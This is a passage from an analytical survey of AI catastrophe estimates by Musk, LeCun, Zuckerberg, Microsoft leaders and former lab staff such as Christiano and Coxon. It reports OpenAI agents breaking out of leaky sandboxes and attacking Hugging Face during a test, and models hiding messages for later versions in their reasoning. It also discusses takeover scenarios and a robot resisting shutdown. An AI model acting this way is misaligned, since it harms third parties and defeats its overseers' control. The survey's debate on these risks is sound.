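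Minton Beddoes supplied the 10% to 20% figure both times and Musk never restated it, although IBTimes UK reported that he had maintained that estimate. She then asked if he would board one of his own rockets with a 10% to 20% chance of its blowing up. According to IT之家's *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026), he said yes, but added that if nobody can stop AI, the only thing left is to make the bad outcome less likely. He was accepting her odds for the sake of argument, so his answer is weak evidence that he still believes them. It is not evidence that he has lowered them either, because looking on the bright side is a choice about what to dwell on. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* said this choice "conveniently serves his own interests", and reported that AI can still take him from "exhilaration to terror" within a day.

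In 2023 Musk asked for a pause, but in 2026 he said that even if a stop button existed, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome is abundance for everyone. That abundance is the most likely outcome is not enough to justify the risk. By the calculation used for Hassabis, a 20% risk is worth taking on average only if the catastrophe would be less than four times as bad as the abundance would be good. Many people would consider human extinction far worse than that. By the same calculation, a pause is easier to justify than a permanent stop, because it would only delay the abundance.

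Musk said in the interview that he expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He thinks it unlikely that humans will still be in control in ten, though he gave no percentage, and he compared their position to that of chimpanzees. He said it would be conceited to imagine that he could control something so much smarter than himself, but that people can give it the right values, so that it cares about them and wants them to flourish. That is a more sensible goal than curiosity, but rival companies describe much the same one.

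Four months later, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Musk expects humans to lose control and hopes that the AI in charge will be kind. If a permanent loss of human control counts as an existential catastrophe, his probability would therefore have to be well above 50%. His 10% to 20% fits only a definition that excludes cases where people lose control for good but are still fine.

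### "Dario is right"

According to MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount*, Musk recorded that interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By September he was citing the attack as a reason for concern. When Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay, Musk shared it on X with the words "Dario is right". According to 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), he later explained that he agreed with Amodei about the seriousness of the risk, but not with the whole plan for slowing down and regulating AI.

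At the All-In Summit on 15 September, an interviewer asked Musk whether we would all be dead within ten years, and he joked that everyone will die some day. TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* reports that he was more serious in the rest of the conversation, warning that the risks will grow as models advance unless developers take more precautions. As an example of a disaster, he described an AI seizing control of military systems and ordering a nuclear launch. He also thought that sufficiently advanced models could escape the restrictions people place on them.

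Musk proposes that rival laboratories, including the leading Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. He first suggested this in July as an extension of Hassabis's proposed standards body, with a week or two for each review. He said he might set aside his quarrel with Altman, whom he has fought in court, if safety required it. In 2023 Musk wanted strong regulation. Fortune reported that he now wants governments to step in only if a company ignores a problem that its rivals have found, because he doubts that officials can judge a frontier model.

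Competitors have the skill to find faults and every reason to report them, but they also have a reason to exaggerate them. A company may also not want to show its best model to the people most likely to copy it. None of xAI's rivals had agreed to the scheme by mid-September, according to StartupCafe's *Elon Musk cere ca OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta şi marile companii chineze*. A review just before release would also come too late to prevent the kind of accident that had alarmed Musk, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

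In the same appearance, Musk mocked his competitors. He said people should believe OpenAI and Anthropic when they call their models extremely dangerous, but found it absurd that they speak of a 10% chance of destroying humanity and then ask investors how many shares they would like. The 10% was Hubinger's personal estimate rather than either company's. The criticism applies at least as well to Musk, who gave his own estimate of 10% to 20% in Riyadh while raising billions for xAI. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had already sold shares to the public when he mocked his competitors.

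## Meta and Microsoft leaders who play the risk down

A person who plays down AI catastrophe may deny that the risk is serious, place it decades away, or accept it but trust people to keep control. These views have different consequences, though press coverage tends to treat them all as dismissive. Someone who denies the risk has no reason to prepare for it, someone who places it decades away can prepare later, and someone who trusts people to keep control has to explain why the control will work.

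| Person | Telling statement or act | Closest view |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, at Meta until 2025 | Calls an AI takeover science fiction | Denies the risk |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Worries more about concentrated power than about other AI dangers | Accepts some risk, trusts control |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta | Co-wrote a plan for deterring reckless superintelligence projects | Accepts the risk |
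| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Isn't worried by AGI arriving quickly | Trusts control |
| Brad Smith, Microsoft | Thought in 2023 that AGI was years or decades away | Placed it far off |
| Kevin Scott, Microsoft | Signed the Statement on AI Risk | Accepts the risk |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | Would stop building AI that people can't align | Accepts the risk, trusts control |

### LeCun's case against catastrophe

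LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, after twelve years, and started AMI Labs to build AI that understands the physical world. He is no more worried than before. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. (In the article itself, his "zero concerns" are about the recent incidents with rogue AI agents, not about extinction.)

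A popular online table of p(doom) figures lists LeCun at below 0.01%, with a note that catastrophe is less likely than an asteroid wiping people out. That comparison implies a much lower number. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes roughly once in 100 million years, or about a 0.0001% chance per century. LeCun has also called every estimate a wild guess, so neither number should be taken as a calculation. But both reflect his confidence that catastrophe is very unlikely, which he bases on three arguments.

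LeCun's best argument is that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in a 2019 essay for Scientific American, in response to the common assumption that a very intelligent machine would want to rule because ambitious humans do. They argued that social animals such as chimpanzees and humans evolved this drive because rank affected how many offspring an animal left. Orangutans are also intelligent, but they live mostly alone and have much less use for it. Even among people, the link between intelligence and wanting to dominate is weak, since few great mathematicians run for office. Machines didn't evolve this way, so in LeCun and Zador's view a machine would want to dominate only if someone built it that way.

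The main reply is that a machine could seek power without wanting it for its own sake. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put this to LeCun in an online debate that year. A robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so a capable enough robot has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Money, computers and freedom from interference would also help with nearly any task. LeCun answered that the robot's reason disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

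That answer works better for short errands than for the long tasks companies now give their agents. LeCun told Forlini that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If he is right, the episode supports Russell, because the agents attacked another company while doing a task, without needing any wish to dominate.

Today's models also learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up human ambitions without having evolved, as Amodei argues. And a machine with no ambitions could still obey an ambitious dictator. LeCun's argument refutes the simplest version of the fear, that intelligence automatically brings a drive for power, but it doesn't rule out that a machine would seek power to achieve some other goal.

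### Whether language models can become dangerous

LeCun's second argument is that current AI is on the wrong path. At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, he called large language models "very limited" and said they would not lead to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). These models learn mainly by predicting the next word. He prefers a design called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), which turns what it observes into an abstract summary and learns to predict the summary of what is missing or comes next. A system watching a ball roll off a table could then learn that the ball will fall, without having to predict every pixel. LeCun thinks planning in the real world needs this kind of internal model.

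In Seoul four weeks later, LeCun said that current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity. iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026) reported his view that, outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have. He also argued that AI improves gradually in many fields, so a system with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and take over.

Mathematics and software are exceptions that pose a problem for his argument. An AI needs software skills to break into computers, and both fields are useful for building better AI. A system could therefore become dangerous while still being bad at folding laundry. Progress could also be gradual in most fields but very fast in the few that matter most for an AI's escape or self-improvement.

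Even if LeCun is right about the limits of language models, those limits only postpone the danger. He expects machines to surpass people eventually, and AMI Labs exists to build the kind of system he thinks could do it. If he succeeds, the limits of language models will no longer reduce the risk.

### Objectives built into the machine

LeCun's answer for those later machines is to build the safeguards into how they choose their actions. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* describes his outlook as engineering optimism, and the design he has promoted since 2022 shows why. The machine considers a possible plan, uses its internal model to predict the result, and adds up the costs. It then carries out the plan with the lowest total:

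total cost = task cost (predicted result) + guardrail costs (predicted result)

The task cost is high if the plan leaves the job undone, and the guardrail costs, which the machine can't change, are high if the plan would, for instance, injure someone. A chatbot trained to avoid dangerous answers can still give one if a user finds the right wording. A machine of LeCun's design would reject a dangerous plan every time, if it predicted the harm and a guardrail covered it.

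Critics object that these two conditions may not hold, because the machine may fail to foresee a harm or engineers may forget to assign a penalty to it. An injury to a bystander is fairly easy to specify, but a gradual loss of human control over the economy is not. A capable planner will also tend to find gaps in the guardrails, because plans that exploit them often appear to have the lowest penalties. Altman noticed this behavior in much simpler programs before he wrote his 2015 essay.

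LeCun would reply that engineers don't need to get everything right at once. He said in Seoul that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than making a jet. Jets became very safe partly because investigators studied crashes and engineers corrected the faults. That process works for AI if early failures are small and visible, as LeCun's belief in gradual progress implies, but not if people can't recover from the first serious failure.

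His reaction to the summer's incidents also weakens the case for his optimism. He told Forlini that they were "totally preventable" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, were "leaky and horribly designed". He said many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He may be right, but if leading laboratories fail at containing agents, which he considers basic engineering, it is hard to be almost certain that they will build flawless guardrails into much more capable systems.

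Suppose catastrophe requires AI to become far more capable than people, seek power and get past its safeguards. If the three were independent, LeCun could keep the total risk below 0.01% by giving each a probability of just under 5%. But he expects the first to happen eventually, so the other two would each need a probability of about 1%. Those two aren't independent, because a careless developer makes both more likely. His arguments are good reasons to reject an estimate of 90%, but they are far too weak to justify 0.01%.

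LeCun dismisses extinction from AI as a fantasy. He has reasons for his view, and he accepts that badly designed AI can cause harm. He also thinks people in AI safety usually have an agenda, though that wouldn't make their arguments wrong.

### Zuckerberg from 2017 to 2026

Zuckerberg has changed his position more than LeCun has. In July 2017, when a viewer of his live video asked about Musk's fears of AI, Zuckerberg said he didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called such talk "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

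Meta later became the largest American champion of open-source AI, which means publishing a model so that anyone can run and modify it. In a 2024 post, Zuckerberg called this "necessary for a positive AI future", partly because it would stop a few companies from holding all the power. He was more cautious in his July 2025 letter on superintelligence, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). A company can't recall an open-source model once people have copied it. Zuckerberg also warned that AI could become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society" (Nolan 2025), but he didn't mention extinction or give a probability.

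In August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote in *The Future is for Everyone* that it was "surprising that the discourse from many developing AI is so filled with doom". The remark resembles his comments from 2017, but the rest of the essay is less dismissive. *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* (Sunnetci, 2026) lists the risks he acknowledged, including biological and chemical misuse and the possibility that increasingly autonomous systems escape human control.

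Zuckerberg told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks other people discuss. Like Altman in his 2015 warning, he ranked the dangers without saying how large any of them is. He proposes spreading advanced AI widely, which he thinks would let people, companies, governments and several competing AI systems keep one another in check.

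A balance of power works best when defenders with the same tools can stop an attacker. That may be true of much hacking, because defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses first. But one person can start a pandemic that billions of cooperative people can't undo. Suppose, hypothetically, that a freely available model lets any user make a dangerous virus, and one in 100 million would do so. With a billion users, the expected number of attackers is ten. Restricting the model would reduce that number but also create the concentration of power that Zuckerberg fears.

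Competing AI systems may also fail to check one another if they share the same flaws, as Amodei fears. Zuckerberg's worry about a single dominant system is reasonable, and Altman shares it. But Zuckerberg hasn't shown that wide access is less dangerous.

### His answer to the calls for a slowdown

After Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that every laboratory has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace and can take its own steps to do so. He said companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). His other reason was that nobody will want to use an agent that ignores its instructions (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026).

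Zuckerberg gave the example of Meta's Muse agent, which the company had delayed for several months to work on safety and security. According to ABC News, he pointed out that Meta hadn't made the delay conditional on its rivals doing the same. He also backed independent evaluators. While he objects to a coordinated slowdown, he was saying by 26 September that companies could pause development over safety concerns and that demand would push them to make their models safe, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

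Liability and customer demand are good incentives to prevent ordinary harms. They are much weaker for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A disaster that costs a hundred times the company's value hurts its shareholders no more than one that bankrupts it, and after an extinction no one would be alive to bring a lawsuit. Customers also mainly want an agent to do what they ask, so their demand doesn't protect against a customer who asks for something terrible.

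In his August essay, he also warned that any policy delaying American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership, though he had accepted a longer delay at Meta. These positions are compatible because one company's delay doesn't hold up the others. But such a delay also does little about a danger that any of them could cause.

In the September post, Zuckerberg urged companies to devote most of their computing power to serving people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. He said Meta had committed to this. He probably would not have given this advice if he thought losing control was impossible. Calling him "dismissive" was fair in 2017, but by 2026 he acknowledged the risk and trusted competition, liability and each company's judgement to contain it.

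Some of Meta's senior staff seem more worried than he does. Wang, who became Meta's chief AI officer in 2025, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* that March with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. The paper treats superintelligence as a matter of national security and loss of control as a real danger. It proposes that states threaten to sabotage one another's reckless attempts to dominate through AI, in order to deter them. Wang wrote this before he joined Meta, so it doesn't represent the company. But Meta's chief AI scientist signed the AI employees' letter of July 2026 while working there, which LeCun seems very unlikely to have done.

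### Nadella, Smith and Scott

Microsoft's leaders don't share one view, although headlines sometimes suggest they do. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026), which is about limits on AI's control, quotes only one Microsoft executive, Suleyman.

Nadella told Wired in June 2023 that AGI arriving quickly wouldn't worry him, because it could bring abundance to eight billion people. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2025, he said no society would let a company blame its AI for harm, so a person or company would have to answer for anything an AI did. He expected the courts to limit what companies could deploy before loss of control became the main problem. This argument has the same weakness as Zuckerberg's reliance on liability, since a court can punish a company only after the harm, and only if the court survives it. Nadella seems unworried, but he says little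 about extinction and doesn't call it impossible.

Smith, Microsoft's president, made the clearest argument that the risk is far off. In November 2023 he told reporters in London that there was no chance of AI more powerful than people within twelve months, and that it would take "years, if not many decades". He was right about the twelve months. His longer forecast looked less likely to hold two years later, when Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under Suleyman.

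But Smith also told the same reporters that the time to focus on safety was now. Earlier that year he had called for safety brakes on AI that runs critical infrastructure such as power grids, so that people could slow it down or switch it off. He compared them to the emergency brakes on trains. He was not dismissive of the risk, since he wanted to prepare for the greatest danger even though he thought it was far off.

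It is also wrong to say that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, plays the risk down, since he signed the Statement on AI Risk. He said in 2024 that the returns from making models larger were not yet diminishing, so he can't rely on LeCun's argument that the technology will soon hit its limits. He may still think the probability of catastrophe is small.

### Suleyman's promise to stop

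Suleyman is the hardest of them to classify, because he has said both dismissive and alarming things. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he argued that AI and synthetic biology would become cheap and widespread, as useful technologies usually have. He warned that this would let small groups cause catastrophic harm, but that preventing it might require surveillance strict enough to create a dystopia. He sought to avoid both outcomes through containment, the ability to monitor a technology, limit it and if necessary shut it down.

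The month the book came out, Suleyman told MIT Technology Review that the debate about existential risk had been a "completely bonkers distraction" from practical problems such as privacy and bias. He may have meant that the debate focused too much on machines with their own goals and too little on people with dangerous tools. Even so, the remark belittled a concern he had endorsed four months earlier by signing the Statement on AI Risk.

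By November 2025 Suleyman was taking AI more seriously. In an essay for Microsoft he proposed "humanist superintelligence", which would serve people and mostly work on particular problems, without unlimited autonomy. A system that diagnoses illnesses better than any doctor doesn't need to set its own goals or move freely around the internet. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) gives the example of a Microsoft system that solved 85% of a medical journal's difficult cases, compared with roughly 20% for human doctors.

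Restricting what a system can do limits the damage if its aims are wrong. But it also removes some of what customers want from a general assistant, and Microsoft's rivals don't have to do the same. A narrow system can also be dangerous if it specializes in designing viruses.

Suleyman told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape human control. The following month he argued on X that companies were talking about alignment too early. He wrote that containment had to come first because "you can't steer something you can't control", and that alignment without enforceable limits amounted to asking nicely.

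His language grew stronger in September 2026. He said controlling a superintelligence is probably "the greatest challenge that we face in the 21st century", according to Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness* (2026). The headline of TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* quotes his warning that AI could become a "catastrophic threat to human civilization". He was criticising Anthropic for training Claude on text that treats its consciousness and welfare as open questions. He thinks an AI that believes it deserves welfare would be harder to switch off, and he doesn't want a "silicon species" with its own goals and property, as Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of ‘Rights’* reported.

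That month he also told CNBC that the industry's warnings were neither "over-alarmist" nor "self-interested". Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI's 'Hugging Face' incident* reported that he was troubled by OpenAI's finding that models had altered their own written reasoning to leave messages for later versions of themselves. He supported regulation, and Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief* that he wanted the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety, which would mean telling third parties how capable their models are.

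On 30 November he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", and that companies should in that case "stop entirely", according to The News International. How this principle applies depends on what counts as being unable to align a system. Altman had said two months earlier that no laboratory had solved alignment, so a strict reading would already require companies to stop work on any system too powerful for today's methods. They could also read it as requiring them to stop only after a system had proved impossible to align, which might be too late.

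Suleyman hasn't said publicly which tests a system would have to fail or who outside Microsoft would judge the results. His promise also covers only what Microsoft builds, although Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI. It does include a condition for stopping, unlike Nadella's appeal to the courts. Suleyman was dismissive in the 2023 interview, but that description no longer fits, because he now considers controlling superintelligence the hardest problem of the century, though he still thinks people can solve it.

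## Higher estimates from former and dissenting staff

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 70% to 80%, roughly three times the highest figure Amodei has given. Most other estimates from former staff and internal critics of frontier developers fall between 10% and 85%.

| Person | Job and date of leaving | Date of estimate | Outcome | Condition or deadline quoted with it | Estimate |
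|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Led alignment at OpenAI until 2021 | April 2023 | An irreversibly damaged future | Within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
| Jan Leike | Led alignment at OpenAI until May 2024 | 2023 | "Doom" | None | 10% to 90% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Policy researcher at OpenAI until April 2024 | 2024 | Destruction of humanity, or catastrophic harm to it | None | 70% to 80% |
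| David Duvenaud | Led a safety team at Anthropic; left by 2025 | 2025 | "Doom" | None | 85% |
| Paul Christiano | Member of OpenAI's non-profit board | September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% |
| Alex Turner | Alignment researcher from Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AI catastrophe | Ten years | About 33% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Safety researcher at OpenAI, then at DeepMind; left by 2024 | Autumn 2026 | Extinction | If someone builds superintelligence | About 50% |
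| Neel Nanda | Still at Google DeepMind | Autumn 2026 | Extinction | None | At least 10% |
| Paul Christiano | Member of OpenAI's non-profit board | November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |

### Christiano's breakdown of 2023

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and then ran the Alignment Research Center. In April 2023 he published separate probabilities for several bad outcomes, because people who asked him for a single figure were asking different questions. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows how these probabilities add up to his totals.

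| Outcome | Total | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% that AI systems built by people take over; 7% that those systems build smarter ones that do |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without a takeover; 15% some other way, such as a permanent dystopia |

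He used "powerful AI" to mean AI good enough to make human labour obsolete. His 20% was an estimate of the chance that more than half of humanity dies, though people often quote it as a probability of extinction. He thought a takeover might leave most people alive, since AI systems could care about humans at least a little.

Less than half of his 46% is the risk of an AI takeover. The rest covers wars, dystopias and foolish commitments that people might make while technology changes very fast.

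These numbers already account for the precautions he expected people to take. He put the chance that AI built by people takes over at 15%, or about 50% if no one tried to prevent it. He claimed little precision for any of them, and said he might answer the same question with 33% one day and 66% another.

### Leike, Kokotajlo, Duvenaud and Turner

Leike gave his range of 10% to 90% in 2023, while he led alignment work at OpenAI. It is wider than Shear's 5% to 50% and excludes only confident predictions of safety or disaster. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He joined Anthropic within weeks to do similar work, so he evidently still thought that research at a frontier developer could help.

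Kokotajlo resigned a month before Leike because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached AGI. In June 2024 he told The New York Times there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. If catastrophe requires superintelligence, his estimate implies that superintelligence is at least 70% likely to arrive and at least 70% likely to cause catastrophe if it does, because the product of two probabilities can't exceed either of them.

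He expects superintelligence very soon. In November 2026, his baseline scenario had an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #194*. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capabilities once AI systems do the research that improves them. That autumn, he also told interviewers that probably nobody would control the result.

Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gave his 85% estimate after leading a safety team at Anthropic. He is a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people could lose their influence without any AI system rebelling. Companies and governments would replace workers, officials and soldiers with AI because it was cheaper or better. They would then depend less on ordinary people and have less reason to look after them. Making each system obey its owner wouldn't prevent this. Duvenaud therefore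 sees a risk of disaster even if alignment succeeds, which probably explains part of the gap between his estimate and those of researchers who worry mainly about misaligned systems.

Turner's estimate of one in three within ten years is one of the few with a time frame. In 2021 he published mathematical results on why optimal decision-makers tend to seek power, which other people cited as a reason to expect a takeover. He isn't an obvious pessimist, though, because in 2024 he argued that many of the standard arguments for extinction were wrong.

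### The "Right to Warn" letter

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company and not to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused when he left, and nearly lost shares worth about $1.7 million, which made up most of his family's wealth.

Vox published the terms in May 2024, days after Leike and Sutskever resigned. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company then dropped the clause and released most former employees from their agreements.

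On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the risks ranged from entrenched inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that might end in human extinction. Companies knew far more about these risks than the public did, they argued, and had only weak obligations to tell governments about them. Laws that protect whistleblowers usually cover illegal acts, but many of the dangers of AI were not yet subject to any law. They asked companies to commit to four things:

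- They should not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding earned pay or shares.
- They should let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They should let current and former staff discuss risks in public, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
- They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

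The fourth demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other channels have failed. The signatories tried to limit it by saying that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists.

Kokotajlo and Nanda signed the letter. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The letter gave no catastrophe probability, but it is good evidence that the public record up to 2024 was missing some opinions.

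### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in a thread on X. The thread had more than 125 million views by the time Mint published *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*.

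He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him as writing that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company had no business launching from its staff chat program, Slack.

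In his most quoted sentence, Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. He was reporting other people's beliefs and gave no probability. He added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. Outsiders can't check those conversations, and a researcher may hear most from colleagues who share his worries.

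Some of Coxon's colleagues confirmed part of his claim. Hubinger publicly backed him, though Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers a decade rather than the roughly four years Coxon had mentioned. Amodei said he mostly agreed. Neither reply shows how common the belief is among the thousands of people who work at the two companies.

Coxon was more measured in some interviews. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they aren't intelligent enough to outwit people on that scale, and that the danger would come from a system that improves itself faster than anyone can supervise it. Mint reported that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. This is consistent with his statement that neither company was acting responsibly, since he regards the race itself as irresponsible. He expected pressure from the race to make companies skip oversight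 steps later. He also thought people exaggerated the threat from rivals and from China to justify going faster.

In other interviews he sounded more alarmed. He told The Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and he told WIRED that the "consensus" was that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity". He said this was literally how his colleagues at Anthropic talked. People can talk that way about a period of important decisions, whatever odds they give on the outcome.

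Coxon was optimistic that companies could coordinate, according to Khaleej Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026), and thought that "warning shots" such as the attack on Hugging Face might make American laboratories more willing to agree on a pace. He thought preventing a global race might also require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He ended by asking researchers whether they should stay quiet because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

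### What Coxon gave up

Coxon left Anthropic after four months. Employees have to stay for six months before their shares vest, so he left without any, although several headlines said he had given up his equity. He told Axios that this meant he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI from his previous job.

At Stanford in November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked Coxon why he hadn't given those up too. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, Coxon answered, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money". He said he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything. That month, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity.

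He could have kept the Anthropic shares by staying quiet for eight more weeks before resigning, so giving them up is good evidence that he is sincere, though not that he is right. The OpenAI shares make him look less selfless, but they don't undermine his criticism of OpenAI, since a shareholder who wanted only to get richer would hardly tell millions of people that the company was gambling with their lives.

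Coxon told Reich that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave. He said he might have achieved more by staying and moving to safety research, and he didn't rule out going back.

### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

The day after Coxon resigned, Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit and its safety and security committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described these figures as subjective beliefs that show roughly how big he thinks the problem is.

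He argues that AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI research, perhaps within several months but perhaps not for several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers. Within six months, they might make more algorithmic progress than people have made since 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He thinks this progress would produce superintelligence.

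He also worries about developers' use of reinforcement learning to train AI agents. This method rewards an agent for succeeding at tasks and so teaches it to get as much reward as it can. An agent trained this way might undermine human control, seek resources or hide what it has done if doing so brings more reward. He has long considered this possible in theory and thinks recent incidents show it is happening in practice.

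The two figures imply that Christiano expected the danger to grow. A steady risk of 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years (1 − 0.96³). To reach 15% over that period, the risk in the second and third years has to average nearly 6%.

He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because he thought the company could reduce the risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", and he said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. He thought the public should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

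He had been calmer than many of his colleagues, but he was never a complete optimist, having put the chance of an irreversibly damaged future at 46% three years before the statement. The newer part of his warning was how soon he thought it could happen. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) nevertheless treated the statement as a change of heart by someone who had long believed that AI would advance gradually and that people would make it safe.

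### "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk"

Christiano sounded more worried in November. In three public lectures in Toronto, he said that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip". He also estimated a "maybe 20 percent" chance that, within a year, misaligned AI stops people from living normally because they are dead, enslaved or suffering collateral damage (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved*").

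On 16 November, Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the chance of a takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they didn't slow down.

These answers are more consistent than they seem. His 20% includes collateral damage from AI that fails to take over, so it should be higher than his 10%. The coin-flip estimate assumes that developers take no precautions that would slow them down, while the 10% accounts for the precautions he expects. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his answers to Patel also imply that superintelligence arriving within the year would have at least a 30% chance of leading to a takeover (10% divided by one third).

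Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, presented 10% as the board member's estimate. That would be a large increase from the 4% he had given ten weeks earlier, in September. But 4% is also closer to 10% than to 1% in relative terms, since 10% is 2.5 times 4% and 4% is four times 1%, so he could have said the same sentence if he still believed 4%. His estimate had probably still risen, because he said the danger had become severe and pointed to new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

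The coin flip is close to his 2023 estimate of about a 50% chance of a takeover if nobody tried to prevent one. He apparently still thinks careless development would be about as dangerous, but he now thinks it could happen in a year or two.

The attack on Hugging Face seems to have influenced him too. In the lectures, he argued that OpenAI's agents had followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, according to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). In his view, the main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and didn't aim for complete control.

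Christiano told Patel that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. If a company later wanted to slow down for safety, a rival using stolen methods could race ahead, and the company would feel unable to stop. Better security would take at least months, and possibly a year. He admitted that few people in the industry agree with him, and said he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

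### Palisade's interviews with insiders

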